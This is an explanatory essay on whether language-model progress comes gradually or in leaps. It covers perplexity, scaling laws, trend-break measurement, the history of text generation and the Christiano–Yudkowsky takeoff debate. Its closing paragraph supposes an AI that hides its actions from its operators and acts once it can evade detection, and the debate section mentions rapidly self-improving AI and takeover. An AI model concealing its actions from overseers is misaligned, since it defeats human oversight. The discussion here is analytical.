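# Gradual progress or leaps: language models within AI research

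## What "gradual" and "leap" mean for AI progress

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. It writes by choosing one piece, adding it, and repeating the calculation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and much of the public discussion of artificial intelligence since late 2022 has been about them. People who follow the field disagree about whether these systems advance gradually or in leaps. Some see them as the latest product of a long tradition of research on text generation, which is one part of a much wider field, and conclude that progress is incremental. Others point to abrupt gains and to systems that now handle much more than text.

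Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent case. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it judged the model's skill at attacking software too dangerous for general release. The accompanying technical report (Anthropic, 2026) described "a striking leap" in test scores over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, though he did count the renewed ability to build larger models as a break. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at exploiting known software flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview had arrived about seven months ahead of the trend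 since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

Whether seven months deserves the word "leap" depends on the standard one applies, and writers on both sides often leave theirs unstated.

### Loss, perplexity and the other yardsticks

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Loss and perplexity are two forms of the same measure of how badly the model predicts these tokens.

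Suppose a text has three words, each a single token, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 when their turns came. Multiplying these gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4: on average the model did as badly as a blind choice among four equally likely words. The loss is the logarithm of that number. In logarithms to base 2, the three words cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and 2² is 4 again. In natural logarithms, which most researchers use, the loss is about 1.39. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

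loss = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower values are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. If the same three words counted as a single token, the model's probability for them would still be 1/64, but the perplexity would be 64.

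In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models, all on a sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below 2.2. That drop looks small given the difference between a fluent chatbot and systems that Pachocki credits with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He adds that nobody knows how low the loss can go, since part of any text is unpredictable, and that near the minimum, smaller reductions in perplexity would accompany larger gains in ability.

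Loss also misses some gains in capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results teach a model to solve science problems or write code. Pachocki concedes that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers greatly increases what it can do but does not improve its perplexity.

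Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, to the size of the model or to the amount of training data. A common form is

loss = *E* + *a* / *C*^*b*

where *C* is compute, *E* is the floor, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past models. With *b* at 0.05, to take a figure for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of whatever loss remains above the floor. The curve is smooth, but it is smooth in compute, and it contains no dates. A company that doubles its compute every year will move steadily down the curve. One that waits and then spends a hundred times as much will see its loss drop at once, and the formula will hold in both cases. Mowshowitz's reading of Mythos has this shape: an ordinary result for a model of that size, and an unusual step in size.

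Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are closer than loss to the work people care about, but they don't separate models well once scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, at first seemed level with Mythos Preview partly because both scored near the top of older tests, and a gap appeared on newer ones. Epoch's Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The tasks may still differ from actual work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the real research tasks models complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations implied.

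### Four things that can jump separately

"AI progress" can refer to changes in performance on some measure, the design of the systems, the resources that go into them, or the attention of researchers. An abrupt change in one is weak evidence of an abrupt change in another.

Performance can jump without any new design, money or interest if the measure has a threshold. If the pass mark is 70, a system whose score rises from 69 to 71 goes from fail to pass. Something similar may explain an episode that Pachocki recounts. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, what he calls groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. This anecdote cannot settle whether larger models really gain abilities suddenly, a question that has its own literature.

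The design of AI systems can change suddenly while their performance stays close to its earlier trend. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main annual contest in image recognition, and similar networks soon replaced the methods that had led the contest. Yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the history of technology last revised in 2020, found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend is based on only two years of contest results, so the finding is rough. One reason a sudden change in design need not produce a sudden change in performance is that new designs often start out worse than the old ones, and people adopt them at about the point where they become slightly better.

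For resources the best example is again Mythos Preview. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious software flaws on public record ran 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It would be natural to credit the model. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and Epoch AI concluded that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws had anyone paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms out of Mythos Preview. So the count of flaws leapt, spending leapt, and the underlying ability to find flaws may have risen only a little. (Epoch is much more confident about the gain in exploiting them.)

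Attention is the hardest of the four to see from outside. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model it already had, and public interest surged after the chat product came out. Similarly, a research topic can fill conferences within a year or two while its best results improve at their usual pace, or its results can improve rapidly for years before many researchers take it up. Paper counts track which topics researchers move to and are weak evidence of how well anything works.

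### Sizing a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what extrapolating past progress would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. The calculation uses the value reached, the value the earlier trend predicted for that date, and that trend's yearly rate of progress.

If a measure stands at 40 and has been rising by 2 points a year, it should reach 42 next year. If it reaches 62 instead, it is 20 points above the trend, which is a discontinuity of ten years' progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It judges separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the discontinuity to be robust.

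By this method, Mythos Preview was a small event. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Capabilities Index. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about the model, quotes figures from that index which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of trend. The essay's own estimate, based on values read off a chart, is a gain of about 8 points in two months, which would previously have taken roughly six. Its title comes from a higher estimate, based on a ratio of slopes that Anthropic published, and its author suspects that the model is an outlier.

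A jump of less than ten years' progress can still matter. The method divides the size of a jump by the earlier rate of progress, so the faster a field is already moving, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity. On Anthropic's index, a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of 136 points in one step, when Mythos Preview's entire score was about 161. A threshold that suits bridges and sailing ships is close to unreachable on such a scale. Stating the size of a jump, with its measure and baseline, is more useful than asking whether it passes the threshold.

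### Jumps, changes of rate, and first appearances

A jump raises a measure once without changing its slope, while a change of rate alters the slope and may involve no single large step. The two are easy to confuse when there are only a few scattered data points. If the measure that went from 40 to 62 in one year then continues at 2 points a year, it reaches 70 by year five. It would also reach 70 by then if it had never jumped but its rate had tripled to 6 points a year. Someone who looked only at the start and at year five would see the same ten-year lead over the old trend in both cases. By year ten, the measure is at 80 with the jump and 100 with the faster rate, a difference that matters a great deal for forecasting.

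Mythos Preview at first looked like only a jump, because Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was almost back on the old trend line. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later charted a longer run of Anthropic's data and argued against a jump alone. In November 2026, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. This is one person's fit to a handful of points, but it shows that whether a model counts as a jump can depend on the models that come after it.

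OpenAI's loss figures are a clearer case of a changed rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate puts the measure roughly four and a half years ahead of the old line, and no single model has to produce the whole gain. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-running research and investment in compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) calls the stretch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 "a huge leap", while *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the same curve as support for the view that pretraining had never stopped producing gains. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The held-out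 sample is also small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the early values.

The date at which progress changes pace also depends on the measure. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. The trend for the whole field can also hide changes at individual companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that people were mistaking Anthropic's doubling for a further acceleration of the whole field.

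The sizing method fails when a capability first appears. If a measure has always been zero, its earlier rate of progress is also zero, and no number of years at that rate would have produced the new value. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, runs a simulated attack on a computer network called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But a model that fails at the last step still counts as a zero, so the earlier zeros may conceal steady improvement. Some achievements can't be partially scored. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of the month's AI news, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help. The proof had passed a formal check by computer, but human mathematicians had not yet reviewed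 it. If it is correct, it is the first proof of the hypothesis, and there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

Progress can also be very fast and still continuous. A measure that doubles every year goes from 128 to 256 to 512. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the last will predict 384 instead of 512. Every year, the result will arrive a year earlier than they expected, because they chose the wrong curve. AI Impacts had this problem with the tonnage of Royal Navy warships, where eleven discontinuities vanish if one expects hyperbolic growth, which is faster than any fixed doubling time allows. One remedy is to fit several candidate curves to the early data and compare how well each predicts the rest, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does. On three of four measures, the curves with an acceleration did clearly better.

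### Two claims

The sceptical argument at the start contains two claims. The first is that language models advance in small steps, so no model scores far above the trend set by earlier models on a stated measure. A change in the rate of progress doesn't refute this, because small steps can come faster, but it does refute the stronger claim that the pace is steady. The second is that any one system is narrow compared with the whole field of AI. "Narrow" could refer to the tasks a system can do, the methods behind it, or its share of research.

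The "therefore" in the argument is unjustified, because it does not follow from AI systems being narrow that they improve in increments. A system confined to a single game could improve enormously overnight and still play only that game. Incremental progress does not support the claim of narrowness either. Language models could have improved by small, predictable steps, each adding a little more of what separate AI systems used to do, until a single model covered a large part of the field.

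## How text generation developed, from letter counts to reasoning models

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that language models come out of a long tradition of research on text generation. The history supports that claim, although the tradition has two branches and today's models descend from only one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces both branches to the early years of AI research. Researchers in the symbolic branch wrote rules of grammar and conversation by hand, while those in the statistical branch counted which words occurred together.

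### Counts and rules

The statistical branch has a forerunner older than the computer. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, marking each as a vowel or a consonant. Vowels made up 43% of all the letters, 13% of those that followed a vowel and 66% of those that followed a consonant. Knowing whether one letter is a vowel therefore helps to predict whether the next one is. Markov wanted to show that a theorem about averages also holds for events that depend on one another, and he did not try to produce text.

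Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used such counts to generate text in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which built up a series of approximations to English. Letters drawn at their usual English frequencies gave strings like "OCRO HLI RGWR". When each letter depended on the one before, he got the almost pronounceable "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE". Doing the same with whole words produced "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". To choose each word, he opened a book at random, read until he met the current word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the search for that new word on another page, so he didn't need a table of counts. In a 1951 follow-up, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated that English is roughly 75% redundant, which means that its letters carry about a quarter of the information they could. He thought the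 figure might be higher if it included structure spanning paragraphs and chapters, which no word-pair method can use.

For decades the symbolic branch produced the more impressive programs. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and fitted the rest into a template, so it might answer "I am sad" with "How long have you been sad?" Modern chatbots are also built for conversation, but they don't use this method. SHRDLU, a 1971 program by Terry Winograd, discussed toy blocks and moved them in a simulated world, using a large set of special-purpose grammar rules. Such programs failed outside the subjects their programmers had written rules for.

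An n-gram model extends Shannon's method by storing how often each word followed the previous *n* − 1 words in some body of text. With *n* = 2 it counts pairs. Suppose the whole body of text is "the cat sat on the mat", "the dog sat on the rug" and "the cat ate the fish". The counts are:

| Word | What followed it, and how often |
|---|---|
| the | cat 2, dog 1, mat 1, rug 1, fish 1 |
| cat | sat 1, ate 1 |
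| dog | sat 1 |
| sat | on 2 |
| on | the 2 |
| ate | the 1 |
| mat, rug, fish | end of sentence, 1 each |

All three sentences open with "the", so generation starts there. "The" occurs six times, which gives "cat" a probability of 2/6 and each of the other four words 1/6. If the draw picks "dog", the next three words must be "sat", "on" and "the". If a second draw then picks "fish", the sentence ends. The result, "the dog sat on the fish", is grammatical and appears nowhere in the original text. Its probability is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. Most readers would find "the dog ate the fish" likelier, but its probability is zero because "ate" never follows "dog" in the original text.

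From the 1970s, speech recognisers used n-gram models to choose between words that sound alike. The recogniser combined the probability of the sounds given a sentence with the probability of the sentence itself, which came from the language model. Statistical translation systems later adopted the same division. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) points out that the translation component needed texts paired with their translations, while the language model could learn from any text in the target language and was therefore easy to enlarge. It adds that these early language models were rarely products in themselves.

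Engineers handled the zeros by falling back on shorter contexts. If the table lacked a three-word sequence, the model used counts for two words or one. Longer contexts remained impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word sequences, almost none of which will occur in any training text. Most n-gram models therefore looked back only two words.

### From tables to neural networks

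*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable values called parameters. Each word in the vocabulary gets a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. The network takes the vectors of the previous few words and calculates a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the vectors along with the network's other parameters.

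In the toy example, "cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and precede "sat", so training would tend to give them similar vectors. Similar inputs to the network lead to similar outputs, so "ate" would now get some probability after "dog", perhaps 0.3, even though it never follows "dog" in the training text. The model still writes one word at a time, and researchers still judge it by perplexity.

On about a million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312 and the best neural system had 252. On 14 million words of news the gap was smaller, with 117 for the n-gram model and 109 for the neural system. Both neural systems still used an n-gram table, averaging its probabilities with the network's. Training on the news text took three weeks on 40 processors.

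Bengio and colleagues credited earlier work, including learned representations of symbols from 1986, a neural approach to language from 1991 and a 1996 network that predicted the next character to compress text. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had also presented a shorter version of the model in 2000. Bengio and colleagues said their new contributions were the large scale and the use of a network to model the statistics of word sequences.

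Their network still saw a fixed window of a few words. A recurrent network removes the window by reading one word at a time and updating a hidden state, a vector that summarises everything so far:

new state = *f*(current word, previous state)

In practice, early words faded from the state, and it was hard to train networks to connect words that were far apart. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that control what the state keeps and discards. These gates allowed information to last over longer stretches.

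Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, joined two LSTMs into a translation system. The first reads the source sentence and compresses it into a single vector. The second is a recurrent language model that starts from this vector and writes the translation word by word. Five such systems together scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). A standard statistical system scored 33.3, and the best one at the time scored 37.0. Feeding in the source sentence backwards gave one of the largest gains, raising a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

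Other researchers that year combined neural networks with older statistical systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a pair of recurrent networks that improved a statistical system's translations by scoring the entries in its phrase table.

The single vector was a weakness because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, their network calculated a weight for every source word and took the weighted sum of the vectors, a mechanism they called attention. It raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 in otherwise similar networks, and longer training brought it to 28.5. Moses, a phrase-based statistical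 system, still scored 33.3 on the same test. The network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 to 35.6, only when the test left out sentences with words outside the network's vocabulary.

### How the transformer works

Recurrent networks were still slow to train after researchers added attention. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that each hidden state depends on all the earlier ones, so the computer has to calculate them in order. Researchers train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do many calculations at once, and recurrence leaves much of that capacity unused. Sutskever and colleagues needed about ten days on eight GPUs to train their model.

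*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed recurrence and kept attention. In the transformer, attention also connects the words within one text, which is called self-attention. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information a word holds, and the value is the content passed on.

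In this example, the network is processing the word "it" in "the cat ate the fish because it was hungry". For simplicity, the example uses only "cat", "ate" and "fish", and the numbers are invented.

1. The network compares the query for "it" with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose this gives 16 for "cat", 0 for "ate" and 8 for "fish".
2. It divides by the square root of the length of the keys. With 64 entries the divisor is 8, and the scores become 2, 0 and 1.
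3. It raises *e* to each score, giving 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each by their total. The weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.
4. It adds up the three values in these proportions. The new vector for "it" now consists mostly of information from "cat".

In matrix form, with queries *Q*, keys *K*, values *V* and key length *d*, all positions together are

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where softmax stands for step 3. Without the division in step 2, "cat" would take 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that such lopsided weights leave training with almost no signal for adjusting them. Their model runs eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, follows them with a small network applied to each word separately, and stacks six such layers. Since attention by itself ignores word order, they add a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position.

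A transformer layer can process all the words in a text in parallel, because the computation for one word doesn't depend on the layer's result for the previous word. One large matrix multiplication produces the queries for the whole text, another produces the keys, and so on. The full text is already available during training, so a language model can predict the next token at every position simultaneously, as long as a mask sets the attention weights on later words to zero. A recurrent network needs a thousand consecutive steps to process a thousand words, while a transformer layer needs a fixed number. This advantage applies to training. When generating text, the model still writes one token at a time, as Shannon did, because the next token doesn't exist yet.

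The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every word with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. When each word is represented by a vector of 512 numbers, a self-attention layer does about a tenth of a recurrent layer's work on a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much on a 5,000-word text.

The large version of the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU in English-to-German translation, 2 points above the previous best, and 41.8 in English-to-French, where the previous best was 41.3. More strikingly, the small version beat the previous best German result with about a twenty-third of the training compute, though it fell short of the older systems in French.

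Much of the Transformer's design came from earlier work. Attention and the division into a part that reads and a part that writes both came from the 2014 translation work. Other researchers had already used self-attention for tasks including reading comprehension and summarisation, and three earlier designs had also tried to reduce step-by-step calculation. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first system of its kind to rely on self-attention without recurrence or its main alternative, convolution.

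### From GPT-3 to agents

OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, used only the half of the transformer that generates text and was trained to predict the next token in a large collection of books. It still needed extra training for each task. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. With GPT-3, a user could often skip the extra training by putting a few examples of the task into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern. GPT-3's architecture was almost the same as GPT-2's, but whether its performance broke with the earlier trend is disputed.

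GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it could follow a question with more questions, as in an exam, instead of an answer. Instruction tuning addressed this. For InstructGPT, in early 2022, OpenAI had people write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that would rank highly. Evaluators preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT was trained in a similar way, and Zhang (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers human feedback the fundamental difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

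This step also had a precedent. Saphra and colleagues recall that in 2003 translation researchers began tuning their systems directly for higher scores on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. They also warn that a ranking does not record why people preferred an answer, and that people tend to reward fluency over accuracy.

Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can do only limited calculation on a hard problem if it has to state the answer at once. Researchers already knew that prompting a model to write down intermediate steps helped. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this at length. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method of this kind with its model R1 in January 2025. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds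 of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning limits one argument for continuity. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that the frequency of words and patterns is the organising principle of language, and that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies of next tokens. On this view, n-gram tables and GPT-3 estimate the same thing, though GPT-3 does so far better. Borchmann still calls the move from counts to learned vectors a crucial innovation. This account describes pretraining well, but it fits the later stages poorly because reinforcement learning rewards a correct proof or a working program even if nothing like it is frequent in any text.

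The agents of 2025 and 2026 also rely on a harness, the software around the model. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. The harness carries it out and adds the output to the text, and the model predicts what comes next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, write software this way. Unlike a model that can only answer, an agent can run its code and correct the errors. Language models had used tools such as web search before 2025, but the newer ones train on long tasks requiring many commands in a row.

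### An earlier era of large language models

In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a keynote at a translation workshop. His main slide plotted translation quality against the number of words in the language model's training text, and each doubling of the text improved quality by about the same amount. Saphra and colleagues date a first era of large language models from this talk. One of them was in the audience and remembers researchers who believed that years of their work had just become irrelevant. They compare this reaction to the one that followed ChatGPT.

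Google trained its 2007 n-gram model on 2 trillion tokens, while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion, so having more text does not account for the difference between the two eras. More data did not turn the earlier systems into a different kind of model, and Google's statistical system still relied on a phrase table when the company retired it.

Saphra and colleagues find that in both eras performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, companies with the most hardware took the lead, and researchers came to distrust their own measures of quality. The companies' lead did not last in the first era. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the contest for translation into English, thanks to KenLM, efficient software for n-gram models. A repeat may be harder, since the compute used for today's models has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than hardware improves.

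The first era also ended abruptly, and they conclude from this that progress is not continuous. Neural networks had been a minor component of statistical translation since 2006. Once GPUs made larger networks practical, neural systems swept the annual contests within about two years. Google Translate switched in 2016, and research on the statistical approach soon declined.

This is good evidence that a new design can quickly displace an old one that had improved smoothly for a decade and seemed unbeatable. It is weaker evidence for a leap in performance. Saphra and colleagues describe abrupt improvements but do not compare them with the earlier trend, and neural and statistical systems had similar scores in 2014. BLEU may understate the change, because it counts matching phrases and researchers suspected early on that it favoured phrase-based systems. This is also only one precedent, and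 Saphra and colleagues caution that history does not always repeat.

### What ancestry can show

Every step in this history had forerunners, but that is not evidence that progress was gradual, because inventions that brought sudden change had forerunners too. The atomic bomb grew out of decades of published physics, and it released more than a thousand times the energy of the largest conventional bombs of its day. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and forerunners are almost certain to exist whether progress is gradual or not. They do count against the claim that a system came from nowhere, but few serious writers make that claim.

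A history traced backwards from GPT-3 can also leave out the methods that performed best at the time. It passes through the neural language models of the 2000s, but the best translation systems of those years used phrase tables. Each line of research may have improved in small steps, while the best results came first from one line and then from another that had not developed from it.

The two sides disagree most about the transformer. Critics of the gradual view say it was a discrete change of design, since a network either has recurrence or does not, and no series of slight adjustments leads from one to the other. Defenders reply that the transformer looks like a huge step beside the simplest neural networks, but a smaller one beside the leading translation systems, which by 2017 were recurrent networks that already had attention. They add that small design changes can also be discrete.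 For example, volunteers competing to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible cut the time fifteenfold with 21 separate all-or-nothing changes.

The defenders are right that a discrete step need not be large. The number of steps in a history also depends on how many intermediate designs the historian lists, so counting them cannot settle whether progress was gradual. Measured effects can, and they don't always match how important a design seems. On the same English-to-French test, feeding sentences in backwards raised one network's BLEU score by 4.7 points, while the transformer raised the record by 0.5. The comparison is rough, because a weak system is easier to improve than a record and the transformer also saved a great deal of compute, which BLEU does not measure.

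## Arguments for expecting steps or leaps, and the record of other technologies

If every invention has forerunners, listing them can't show whether AI advances by steps or leaps. Several writers have instead argued from general premises about how technology improves and looked to other inventions for evidence. The best-known exchange is between Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI during its early work on large language models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

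Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano calls his scenario a slow takeoff because weaker systems would transform the economy before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky expects output to stay roughly on trend until an AGI abruptly ends human civilisation. Most of their premises would also apply to language models, and some to any technology.

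### Premises for steps

Christiano's main premise is that a slightly worse version usually comes before a good one. Most machines combine many improvements, and engineers can usually build something useful before they have the last one. He infers that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will change the world almost as much.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's comments on the essay and a conversation between the two. Yudkowsky grants that the worse version will come first, perhaps by only hours, but denies that 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the impact. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value, and no forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth of its transactions. His example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. He argues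 that it added little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength.

In a later published conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. The commercial examples have a different weakness, which is that online retail and digital currency tend to reward the leader disproportionately. A product that is only slightly worse can still have few customers, so market value is a poor guide to how much worse it was.

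The second premise is competition. Christiano argues that if someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a general version of this argument. In its example, current guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500. Manufacturers will then accept almost a hundred times the cost to make a gun that passes the threshold. When one succeeds, bullet speed jumps, but the gun is also far more expensive, so value for money hardly changes.

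This reasoning depends on investors recognising a technology's value in time. Yudkowsky points out that the results of the slightly worse system often don't persuade a board to spend $100 million. Grace (2020) observes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that scientists seem not to have understood that a nuclear bomb was possible until it was already worth developing on a huge scale. Christiano answers that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily. That is more plausible for language models today, with several rich companies competing to build them, than it was for aeroplanes in 1903, although companies can't exploit an idea that nobody has had yet.

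His third premise, that large jumps have been historically uncommon, is a factual claim, and AI Impacts' historical study bears on it directly.

### Premises for leaps

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human species. Humans became much more capable within a few million years of their ancestors diverging from those of chimpanzees, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls very rapid compared with earlier progress. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Evolution selected human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and they turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants.

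Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can change very fast as a side effect. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so they would have built a useful chimpanzee before building a human. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe less to superior individual brains than to language and other ways of sharing inventions within a group.

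Yudkowsky replies that what evolution selected for doesn't matter here. He argues that natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so a small change to a brain must be able to open up many new domains at once, and AI researchers might find a similar change. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such simple changes probably existed and asks whether human developers would miss them, as evolution did for so long. That seems to be the main point in dispute. Human evolution is good evidence that leaps in general ability are possible, but it is only one case, so we can't infer much from it about how likely leaps are when thousands of engineers are looking for the improvement.

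Some systems, moreover, do almost nothing until every part is in place or some quantity passes a critical value. The Wright brothers' earlier machines, Yudkowsky notes, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. His other example is the nuclear pile. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, and *k* is below 1, one fission leads to a total of

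1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999, and in each case the reaction then ends. At 1.001 the reaction never dies out. After 10,000 rounds, a round contains about 22,000 times as many fissions as the first, compared with about a 22,000th as many at 0.999. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that improves itself. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky answers that the interval could be a month or an hour.

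AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. In the formula for the pile, the total climbs from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as *k* approaches 1, so a physicist who could measure *k* would see the threshold coming. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for AI research, which makes a threshold harder to predict and also harder to argue for.

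The last premise is that smooth improvement can have abrupt consequences. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing because it knows they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything is free to act. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until they can reach the next island. AI could have a similar effect on the economy when it goes from slightly worse than human workers to slightly better.

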